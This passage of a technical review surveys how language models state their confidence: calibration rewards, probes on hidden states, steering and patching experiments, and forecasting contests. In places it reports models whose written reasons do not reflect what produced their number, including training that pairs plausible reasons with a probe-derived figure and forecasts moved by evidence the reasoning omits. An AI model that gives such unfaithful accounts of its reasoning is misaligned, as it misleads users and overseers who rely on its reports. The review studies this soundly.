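The group is the set of replies to the same question, eight in the experiments. If six are right and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.875 for a right reply and 0.375 for a wrong one. Including the group's success rate makes the target less noisy than a 1 or 0 alone, and including y gives right replies a higher target than wrong ones.

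Absolute error is a questionable choice because it isn't a proper score. If the model can't tell which of its eight replies are right, it should state 0.75. Its average error would then be 0.19, but stating 0.875 every time would reduce it to 0.125. With squared error, 0.75 would be best. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach produces calibrated numbers, but the proof assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

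DCPO still did better than RLCR in their tests on the five maths benchmarks, with 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139. When they kept the targets but stopped separating the credit, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE roughly doubled to 0.258. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) points out that the separation is incomplete, since both signals still update the same weights.

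DCPO was meant to remove the loss of accuracy caused by RLCR, but that loss may depend on the setup. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model with both methods, accuracy was 65.3% for RLCR and 64.7% for DCPO, compared with 64.2% for a plain correctness reward. DCPO had the lower ECE on maths (0.122 compared with 0.145) but not on other tasks (0.324 compared with 0.312).

### A loss on the whole distribution

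These rewards judge only the number that the model happened to write. ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, scores the probabilities of all the candidate numbers at once. Let qᵢ be the probability of writing i on a scale from 0 to N, usually 100. For an answer with y = 1 if right and 0 if wrong,

loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

If η is the chance that the answer is right, the expected loss is

η(1 − η) + Σ qᵢ (i/N − η)²

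The sum is linear in the weights qᵢ, so the optimum puts all the weight on one number, the candidate closest to η. For η = 0.667 that is 67. The stated number, the average of repeated replies and the expected number are then equal. The only exception is an exact tie, such as η = 0.665, where any mixture of 66 and 67 does equally well.

Training pushes the model only weakly toward this point once it is close. If the ferry's true chance of reopening were 70%, the earlier distribution over 60, 70, 80 and 90 would have an expected loss only 0.008 higher than always writing 70, compared with 0.084 higher for always writing 99. A trained model may therefore still spread probability over several numbers, and its expected number may differ from the one in any single reply. If training instead squared the error of the expected number, it would not push the model toward a single number, because every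 distribution with a mean of 70 would have the same loss.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA alone and tested their stated numbers there and on four other datasets, covering school maths, trivia, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions:

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | Average ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 |
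| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 |

On HotpotQA, training with the loss removed most of the calibration error for Llama and Ministral but only a third of it for Qwen. All three models improved on the other datasets too, but by less. The training also improved the ranking when the models gave their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", even though the training used only numerical confidence.

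### Numbers that a model rarely writes

A reward can't teach a model to use a number it never outputs. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per maths question from Qwen3-8B and two other reasoning models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also came with high confidence.

Suppose a model writes "95%" in 999 replies out of 1,000 and "40%" in the other, and the true chance is 40%. Wang and colleagues show that, for a Brier reward, the push on a number's logit is

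(probability of the number) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

For "40%" this is 0.001 × 0.30, or 0.0003. If the model already wrote "40%" in a tenth of its replies, the push would be about 90 times stronger. In practice the model samples only a few replies per question, so "40%" would usually not appear in any of them. The gradient of ConfTuner's loss has the same probability factor, but it includes every candidate number, whether or not the model samples it.

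The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 replies to each question and replaces the confidence stated in each reply with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own correctness (1 or 0). It then draws the same number of replies for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence from all of these replies but the reasoning only from the correct ones.

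This gives reinforcement learning a wider range of numbers to work with. Each cell below shows the result without and with the extra round:

| Method | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.694 → 0.713 | 0.312 → 0.182 |
| DCPO | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.681 → 0.728 | 0.324 → 0.173 |

Three other reinforcement learning methods improved as well. On other tasks, CalibSFT alone cut the original model's ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

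One reason may be that imitating target numbers and minimizing a scoring loss have different optima. Wang and colleagues prove that their targets average to the true success rate, which would be enough for a squared-error loss. But the imitation step teaches the model to reproduce the targets as text. If the model succeeds on 75% of attempts and can't tell which ones succeeded, it learns to write 0.875 three times in four and 0.375 otherwise, so its replies average 0.75 but no single reply gives that number.

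### A pre-registered failure

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) unintentionally tested what happens when the training data lack low numbers. The preregistered plan was to train Gemma 3 4B to state its own success rate. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the targets ranged from 5% for no right answers to 95% for ten. To avoid teaching false answers, Cacioli followed the plan and kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right.

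The AUROC of stated confidence on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the plan's rules required stopping. The filter had removed nearly all the low targets, so always writing 95% matched the training data very well, and the model wrote its top confidence in 98.4% of replies.

Cacioli then put the removed questions back, a change that wasn't in the registered plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. On a multiple-choice test not used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616.

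The trained model gave almost every answer a probability of either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so both numbers were off by about 17 or 18 points. Replacing them with 22% and 77% would fix most of the calibration error on similar questions, but it wouldn't create any intermediate forecasts. Accuracy on trivia was still down by 7.5 points.

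In the same study, before training, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and a probe on its last layer reached 0.805. Training raised the stated number's AUROC above the entropy's but not as high as the probe's. Cacioli also compares the stated number with ten-sample agreement, which had an AUROC of 0.999, but that score counts correct samples, so a user couldn't compute it for a new question without the answer key.

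### Tuning the weights under a head

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) compared frozen and tuned models and found that trained heads can gain from changes to the model too. It also tested adapters without a separate output layer. In this version, the researchers ask the model whether an answer is right, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and read the token probabilities.

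That version clearly beat the frozen probe, especially on written answers. Even when trained only on multiple-choice questions, it did better on written answers than a frozen probe trained on written answers. Adding more labels helped less after about 5,000.

Damani and colleagues report a similar gap, although their tuned model is a separate copy that reads the first model's solution. In the HotpotQA table above, the tuned model has an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.55 for the frozen probe, and its ECE on other tasks is 0.24, compared with 0.38. After maths training, the tuned model again has the higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.65), but the frozen probe has a slightly lower ECE on other tasks (0.30 against 0.33).

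A tuned model partly learns which questions are hard. The 2024 study replaced the answers in its training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so the model could learn only from the questions. The tuned model still did about as well as the frozen probe, though much worse than with the real answers. Classifiers using general-purpose text embeddings from other models also matched the frozen probe. The probe may therefore have learned little beyond how hard a question is.

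### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

Both of those frozen probes read the last layer. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, got much better results from layers nearer the middle. They fitted a logistic probe to trivia questions, using the hidden state after the model's reasoning and just before its answer. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's ECE on trivia was 0.015, against 0.178 for stated confidence. On three other sets of factual questions, the ECE was between 0.014 and 0.078 for the probe and between 0.436 and 0.661 for stated confidence.

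Most users can't read hidden states, so the researchers trained the model to write the probe's number in its replies. They sampled 20 replies to each question, scored each one with the probe, and replaced the stated confidence with that score. A second model checked that the wording still suited the new number. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited replies, and the resulting model states its confidence without the probe.

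The table compares this with other ways of correcting Qwen3-14B's stated number. All the methods used trivia questions for training or fitting:

| Stated number | ECE, trivia | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Recalibrated with a rising curve | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on the question's success rate | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
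| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Trained on the probe's score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the probe's average for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Recalibration did as well as any other method on trivia but much worse on the other datasets. The choice between ConfTuner and the probe's average is closer than the ECE suggests, because on those other datasets ConfTuner ranked answers better and had a slightly lower Brier score (0.136 compared with 0.141). Xi and colleagues ran ConfTuner only once.

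Training on success rates, the kind of label that Lin and colleagues used, worked less well than training on the probe's scores, even though the success rates were closer to the model's real accuracy on the training questions. To find out why, Xi and colleagues built a mixed set of labels that ranked the replies as the probe did but used the values of the success rates. Training on these labels cut the ECE on other datasets from about 0.23 to 0.145, so most of the probe's advantage comes from its ranking. Their explanation is that the probe's score depends only on the model's hidden state, so the model can learn a rule for it. Success rates also vary for reasons that the hidden state doesn't capture, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question.

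The trained model has the same limits as the probe. The probe predicts well which questions the model can answer, but its AUROC was only 0.65 for separating right from wrong answers to the same question. When the model gave the same wrong answer regardless of how the options were ordered, its stated confidence stayed high. The probe's ranking carried over from trivia to maths problems, but its probabilities did not.

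The editing step also makes the model's stated reasons poor evidence of how it arrived at its number. In one training example, the model wrongly names York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, and gives about 85% confidence on the grounds that it has heard this before. The procedure changed 85 to 66 and left the reason unchanged. A model trained on such replies learns to put plausible reasons next to a number that came from a probe.

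ConfTuner trains only the final number, which can then disagree with the model's reasoning. This problem is more visible, since a reader can see the disagreement in the reply. About 22% of replies also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning. In 28% of those, ConfTuner's final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% after training on the probe's scores.

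## Experiments inside the network: where a stated confidence comes from

Xi and colleagues had to train a model before its stated confidence matched a probe's estimate from its hidden states. Stated probabilities, token probabilities and trained heads may therefore measure several different quantities inside a model, or one quantity with different errors. Correlations can't fully show which is right, so researchers have also changed hidden states while a model runs and recorded the effect on its stated confidence.

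### A confidence formed just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues asked whether a model works out its stated confidence only when it has to write the rating, or while processing its answer, retrieving the result later. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned Google model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, and instructions to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with "Confidence:".

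A hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the state at the line break can't reflect the rating instructions that follow. If that state already encodes a confidence estimate, changing it should shift the later rating. As a control, the researchers made the same changes at the next token.

In the steering experiment, the researchers averaged the model's states over 25 correct answers it had rated "Almost certain", then subtracted the same average for 25 correct answers it had rated "No chance". Adding the scaled difference at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, just before the model writes its rating, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35.

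Patching means copying a hidden state from one run into another. The researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which pushed ratings to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original state at the line break in layer 25 then recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

Noising replaces a state with an average over many questions, which removes information specific to the current question. Noising the state at the line break partly disrupted the ratings, so the model normally uses some of the information there.

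The swap experiment replaced the line-break state of a highly rated answer with the state from a low-rated one, or the reverse. The rating moved towards that of the donor answer, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between two answers with similar ratings had much less effect. This is good evidence that the state carries a confidence level and not just the content of the answer.

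Attention blocking prevents one token from drawing on another. For this test, the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10%, the same as the control | none |
| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |
| Final colon to line break | about 21% | 30 to 36 |

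The information therefore seems to move from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. The model doesn't appear to evaluate the answer again at the colon.

Most of these effects are partial, and Kumaran and colleagues call this route the main one but perhaps not the only one. With the longer prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could also travel through the instructions in between. The prompt also begins with a statement that the model will see an answer it gave earlier, which might already suggest an evaluation.

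The main pattern also appeared with a scale from 0 to 100, on maths and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen2.5 7B. It was less clear in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering. Patching and swapping worked in that model, but adding noise at the line break had no effect. Probes found similar information at the end of the written reasoning, so the model may also have been able to retrieve it from there.

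### How little token probabilities explain

Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that stated confidence is not just a report of token probabilities. The average log-probability of each answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in the confidence that the model stated in the same run, and 8.4% in a second run, where the prompt supplied the answer. By comparison, the ratings from one run explained 40% of the variance in the ratings from the other.

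Combining six summaries of the token probabilities, including the lowest probability and the first token's probability, raised the share explained to 10%. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering, patching or adding noise to the hidden state just before the answer, which produces the answer's first token, had no effect on the confidence ratings.

An unfavourable context probably doesn't explain the small overlap. The prompt that produced the answers already contained the confidence instructions, and Kim and Kang found that token scores ranked answers well in that kind of context. In Gemma, too, the token score separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 compared with 0.71), though two scores can be similarly useful for detecting errors and still have little in common.

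Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The extra 38% shows that stated confidence contains something that token probabilities don't, but that something could just as easily be a bias as extra knowledge about the answer.

### What the extra part predicts

A later experiment suggests that much of the extra part has little to do with correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence. In a separate prompt, they then chose whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The rating prompt didn't mention this choice.

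Across eight models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would answer or give up better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. Token probabilities showed no such difference. This gap doesn't yet prove that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If a model gives up whenever a noisy estimate of correctness falls below some threshold, that estimate will predict giving up better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

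Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that a straight-line fit on token probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64. It predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. In these models, the remainder seems to reflect the model's tendency to stand by an answer.

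Probes on the state just after the answer gave similar results. In Gemma 4 31B, the best AUROC was 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later give up and about 0.66 for predicting whether its answer was correct. Some of this gap is expected, because the choice to give up depends on the model's own computation, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model gave up, so the rating and the choice share at least some causes.

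### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked separately for accuracy and stated confidence in hidden states. They used three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and reported the main geometric results for the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 7B. One prompt asked the model to solve a problem without mentioning confidence. Another asked how likely it was to solve the problem and told it not to attempt a solution.

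One linear probe was trained to predict how often the model solved each problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict the model's stated confidence. On new questions, the probes reached an R² of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The hidden states therefore contained a good deal of information about both.

The probes' weight vectors were nearly at right angles. Their cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of success and its stated confidence separately, and that it doesn't use the information represented inside it about its accuracy when it writes the number.

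They then compared two other directions, one running from the average state for low stated confidence to the average state for high stated confidence, and the other running from low to high accuracy in the same way. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between these directions rose to 0.26. When the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the direction of higher stated confidence pointed partly away from the direction of higher accuracy.

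Miao and Ungar call this reversal "reasoning contamination", but their experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused it. With the combined prompt, the model must give the rating before the solution, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The reversal therefore comes from the change in instructions, perhaps because the model was preparing to solve the problem.

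### Why right angles don't show independence

Suppose two entries of a hidden state have a correlation of 0.9 and equal variance. One probe reads only the first entry, with weights (1, 0), and the other reads only the second, with weights (0, 1). The weight vectors are exactly at right angles, but the probes' outputs have a correlation of 0.9. For weight vectors w and v, the correlation is

wᵀCv / √(wᵀCw × vᵀCv)

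where C contains the variances and covariances of the entries. The cosine leaves C out, so it equals the correlation only in special cases, such as when all entries are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The reverse can also happen. A probe with weights (1, −1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the first probe, but their outputs have a correlation of only 0.22.

Probe weights are also a poor guide to how a state changes. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), a paper on analysing brain activity, explains that a linear model may give an uninformative input a large weight because it helps cancel noise. If one entry contains a signal plus noise and another contains only the same noise, the best probe subtracts the second from the first, but when the signal changes, only the first entry moves. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) therefore distinguishes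 the direction that best detects a concept from the direction in which states move as the concept changes. This is one reason the cosine between Miao and Ungar's differences between averages can be 0.26 while the cosine between their probe weights is close to 0.

Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this problem and ran further tests with up to ten directions for each quantity. The last column gives the result each test would produce in the example with a correlation of 0.9:

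| Test | Result in Qwen2.5 7B | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between probe weights | below 0.04 | 0 |
| Average angle between the two sets of directions | 76° to 80° | 90° |
| Share of R² for stated confidence left after removing the accuracy directions | 96% to 99% | 100% |
| Highest correlation between combinations of the two sets | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Highest R² when predicting one quantity from the other's directions | 0.056 | 0.81 |

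The example passes the first three tests, so only the last two can rule out a strong correlation. Both show a weak link in this model. The accuracy directions in these tests explained less than a third of the variance in accuracy, so better ones might reveal a somewhat stronger link. Miao and Ungar's claim that the two quantities are largely separate therefore holds up fairly well for Qwen2.5 7B, but the support comes from the last two tests, not from the right angles.

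### Do the two studies conflict?

The Gemma study describes stated confidence as a sophisticated evaluation of the answer, while Miao and Ungar find it nearly unrelated to accuracy, but the two studies measured different things. Gemma rated an answer that was already in the prompt. Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances on problems they hadn't solved, so there was no answer to evaluate and no internal state just after one. Gemma was also much larger and instruction-tuned, while Miao and Ungar's main geometric results come from a pretrained model.

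Model size can't be the whole explanation. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, and its confidence ratings for its trivia answers had an ECE of 0.06. The pretrained version had an ECE of 0.36 on Miao and Ungar's maths problems. The task, prompt and training all differ between the two results, so we can't tell from them which difference matters most.

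The two findings are also compatible, because a model can form its confidence just after the answer and still base it largely on something other than correctness. Kumaran's later study supports this in larger, instruction-tuned models. It found that the extra part of stated confidence didn't predict correctness. It also reports nearly orthogonal directions for correctness and the later choice, which is weaker evidence. A direct test would apply Miao and Ungar's last two checks to Gemma's state at the line break.

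### Steering the stated number towards the probe's

Miao and Ungar used their findings to correct stated confidence in two stages. First, their accuracy probe, recalibrated on labelled questions, gives a target confidence for each new question. They then look up how strongly to steer the model so that, on average, it states that target. To compute the steering vector, they run the model on the same question with different instructions, such as to be extremely cautious or to trust its reasoning, and take the average difference between its internal states for high and low ratings.

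On maths problems, changing the steering strength from −0.75 to 0.75 raised Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 18% to 86%. Vectors from maths problems also shifted confidence on other kinds of question, though only slightly for Qwen. But because the vectors come from instructions about how confident to be, they may partly capture a cautious or confident manner.

The full procedure greatly reduced the calibration error on maths problems:

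| Model | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The comparison favours the new method because only it used labelled questions. The results also omit the probe's calibration error, so a user can't tell whether steering adds anything to reading the probe directly. In the ferry example, if the trained head outputs 62% and the model states 70%, the procedure would steer the model towards writing 62%, and the reader would learn nothing beyond the head's estimate.

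The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Each final number is the average of 50 steered ratings, and the model has to solve the problem in a separate run, because its answers were less accurate when it was steered while both solving the problem and rating its confidence. Miao and Ungar tested only fairly small models on questions with checkable answers.

### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

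Other researchers have looked for the parts of a network that make a model too confident. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced high stated confidence to particular heads and MLPs in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2.

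The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answers with the correct ones. To measure the effect, they subtracted the average logit for low confidence numbers (0 to 30) from the average for high ones (70 to 99). They kept the cases where the correct answer sharply reduced this difference, and searched for the connections between components that accounted for the change.

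Cutting the 3,000 most important connections in each network, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the gap. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and many were the same across different sets of questions.

In a control experiment on Qwen, replacing the model's own answer with the correct one lowered the gap by 8.5 on average, but replacing it with another wrong answer of the same type lowered the gap by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase lowered it by 8.7. The components therefore respond when the model's own answer is replaced, whether or not the new answer is correct. This agrees with Kim and Kang's finding that models gave their own wrong answers slightly more confidence than another model's. But Zhao and colleagues had selected cases where replacing the answer reduced confidence. In cases where the correct answer raised it, the ten most important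 components were entirely different, so these components aren't a general confidence mechanism.

Steering the ten most important components reduced the ECE on one trivia set from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. In Llama, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, probably because the ratings moved closer to the overall success rate. Platt scaling of the stated numbers reached an ECE of 0.008 on the same set without changing the network. The experiment is useful evidence about what causes high ratings, but recalibration is an easier way to fix them.

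In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to token probabilities. They used fewer than 50 examples to find attention heads that contributed to confident wrong answers or didn't support confident correct ones. Switching off about six to eight heads for every question improved calibration on five multiple-choice tests and largely preserved accuracy. They didn't test whether the same heads affect stated confidence, so a model's token probabilities and its written ratings could be overconfident for different reasons.

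### What a causal test adds to a probe

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use for its rating. In Gemma, probes could predict stated confidence from the token after the line break, but steering, patching or noising that token had no effect. A researcher with only the probe results might have concluded that the rating came from that token.

The same caution applies to the "readout failure" that Cacioli describes, in which a model has good information about its accuracy but doesn't put it into words. In Gemma 3 4B, the best probe separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did, but this doesn't show that the model has an unreported estimate of its own accuracy. The probe may have built the estimate from features the model uses for other purposes.

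Causal tests can also be misleading. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), steering Gemma 3 27B changed the rate at which it declined to answer multiple-choice questions from 66.5% to 7.0%. The researchers built the steering vector by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over declining with questions where that preference was weaker. Adding this vector should make the model decline less often even if the vector represents only a preference for answering. The experiment shows that the vector affects the model's choice, but not that it represents the model's chance of being right.

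On the ferry question, where the trained head gave 62%, a researcher could shift the hidden state along the head's weight vector and see whether the model's stated 70% changed. If the stated number stayed the same, the head could still be a good forecaster, but the researcher would learn little from it about how the model arrived at 70%. Even a change wouldn't show whether the repair schedule had mattered. To test that, the researcher could run the question with and without the schedule, copy the hidden state just after the answer from one run to the other, and measure how much of the difference in stated confidence the copied state reproduced.

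## Evidence from forecasting real events

Nearly all the questions in the experiments described so far already had answers, so a model might have seen the answers in its training text. A forecasting question avoids this problem if the event happens after that text was collected. Chance also affects most events, so a forecaster doesn't aim for certainty the way someone taking a quiz would.

Researchers usually test a model on events that have already happened, but after its training text was written. This works only if nothing in the test reveals the outcome. Murphy's forecasting agent searches the web, so Murphy limited the searches by date, had a second model screen the results, and blocked the sites used to determine the answers. An audit still found information from after the date limit in 1.5% of the remaining search results.

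### How leading systems compare with people

According to Murphy, most forecasting agents run a language model in a loop. The model reasons and searches until it submits a written probability, and the software may then average several runs or recalibrate the result. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which covers 39 developers, concludes that the software around the model matters much more once everyone uses a frontier model.

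A score means little on its own, because some questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, are much easier than others (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Contests therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, and the best agents now do about as well as skilled people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 1.25 points in the spring and 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

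These contests can miss small differences. In the spring round, the professionals forecast only 99 of the 297 questions, according to Metaculus.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, and parity here means that the models' scores and theirs are statistically indistinguishable (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

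Some ForecastBench questions come with a current market price, which limits what the scores can show about a model's own judgement. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared entrants' forecasts with the prices they had received. Among entrants with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. An entrant could therefore do well on these questions just by repeating the price.

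Murphy included a baseline that uses no language model. It repeats the market price where there is one, and otherwise forecasts the rate at which similar questions have come true. Murphy's agent beat this baseline overall by 3.4 points on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The gain was 4.5 points on questions about data series such as share prices, but only 2.3 points on market questions, where it could be due to chance.

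### A probe and a stated number on the same forecasts

These contests show how well written forecasts can do with good research, but they don't compare written forecasts with trained heads. Sarfati and colleagues made that comparison with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model its developers had trained by reinforcement learning to make forecasts. Each prompt contained a question about the news and usually five articles. The model had to give a short answer, such as the court where a hearing would take place, and the probability that it was right. The researchers collected ten replies to each of 302 test questions and used a language model to judge whether each answer matched the outcome.

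The model was right about 37% of the time, but its average stated confidence was about 50%. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. Stated confidences below 50% were close to the actual frequencies.

The probe used layer 21, late in the model's reasoning. It separated right from wrong answers about as well as the stated number did (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758, respectively). The difference was in calibration, both on the test questions and on questions based on two other news sources:

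| Questions | ECE, probe | ECE, stated number |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The probe still outperforms the stated number on unfamiliar questions, but its error on the Al Jazeera set is more than three times its error on the test set. The stated number ranks the Al Jazeera answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.587.

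Sarfati and colleagues interpret the calibration gap as a failure of self-report, in which the model's hidden states contain a better estimate than the one it states. The equal AUROCs suggest a simpler explanation. The probe had learned from labelled answers how often the model is right, while the stated number hadn't been adjusted using those labels. A rising curve fitted to the same labels could lower a stated 93% to about 70% and a stated 75% to about 44% without using hidden states. Platt scaling wouldn't suit this model, because a Platt curve through those two points would also lower 30% to 16%, and the low numbers were already about right. Isotonic regression could leave them nearly unchanged. The forecasting tests don't include stated numbers recalibrated by either method.

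This explanation doesn't fully cover the results for two general-purpose models, because there the probes also ranked the answers better:

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated number | ECE, probe | ECE, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

A probe could get this advantage from a draft of the answer in the model's reasoning. GLM-4.7-Flash often wrote such drafts, and GLM-4.5-Air sometimes wrote a probability before finishing its reasoning, so Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison without those replies. The probe's lead in AUROC was then 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which could be due to chance because only 423 of the 2,960 replies were usable. For GLM-4.5-Air, the lead was 0.110, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.069 to 0.149.

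Adjusting GLM-4.5-Air's stated numbers with a rising curve couldn't give them that better ranking, because it would leave them in the same order. The probe may still have learned mainly which kinds of question are hard. The researchers ruled out the length of the reasoning as an explanation, but they didn't test a classifier given only the words of the question, like the one Ghosh and colleagues used.

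Only the mathematics test used labels for the stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, which rewards reasoning and confidence separately, and tested it on 580 attempts at competition problems. The probe was trained on a different set of problems. After isotonic regression, stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). (The paper gives the difference as 0.040, which doesn't match these values.) The probe still ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, the token probabilities of the whole response.

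On the original Qwen3-8B, the researchers compared the probe only with token probabilities, which it beat on both measures. Its ECE was 0.083, compared with 0.270 for recalibrated token probabilities. The mathematics results therefore support using probes to rank answers, but they don't show that a probe is better calibrated than a recalibrated stated number.

### Whether the reasoning explains the forecast

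Readers can check the reasons that usually come with a written forecast, but this helps only if the reasons affected the number. To test whether they did, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from Eternis-Forecaster 8B's prompts. They compared the average of three forecasts made without the article with the average of three made from the full prompt. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed, beyond the usual variation between runs.

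In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary runs. Across all cases, the size of the change in the forecast correlated only weakly with the size of the change in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.22).

The reasoning therefore seems to leave out some of what moved the forecast, but chance could explain many of these cases. If single replies typically varied by 6.6 percentage points, averages of three replies would differ by more than five points in about 35% of comparisons even with no article removed, which matches the share the researchers found. Their measure of the reasoning also compares only words and characters, so a long text could lose one important remark without changing the score much.

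In a second experiment, the researchers added a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to each of 489 prompts. The model followed the article and cited it in 81% of cases, mentioned it but didn't follow it in 15%, and followed it without mentioning it in 2.5%. Its reasoning therefore usually disclosed the false evidence, but the model followed that evidence far too often. The 2.5% isn't comparable with the earlier 23%, because here the researchers checked for a mention of the article rather than a change in wording.

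The probe followed changes in the forecast more closely than the reasoning did. Across both experiments, the size of the shift in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the size of the shift in the stated number. The probe's output and the stated number moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and 79% of the time in the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same.

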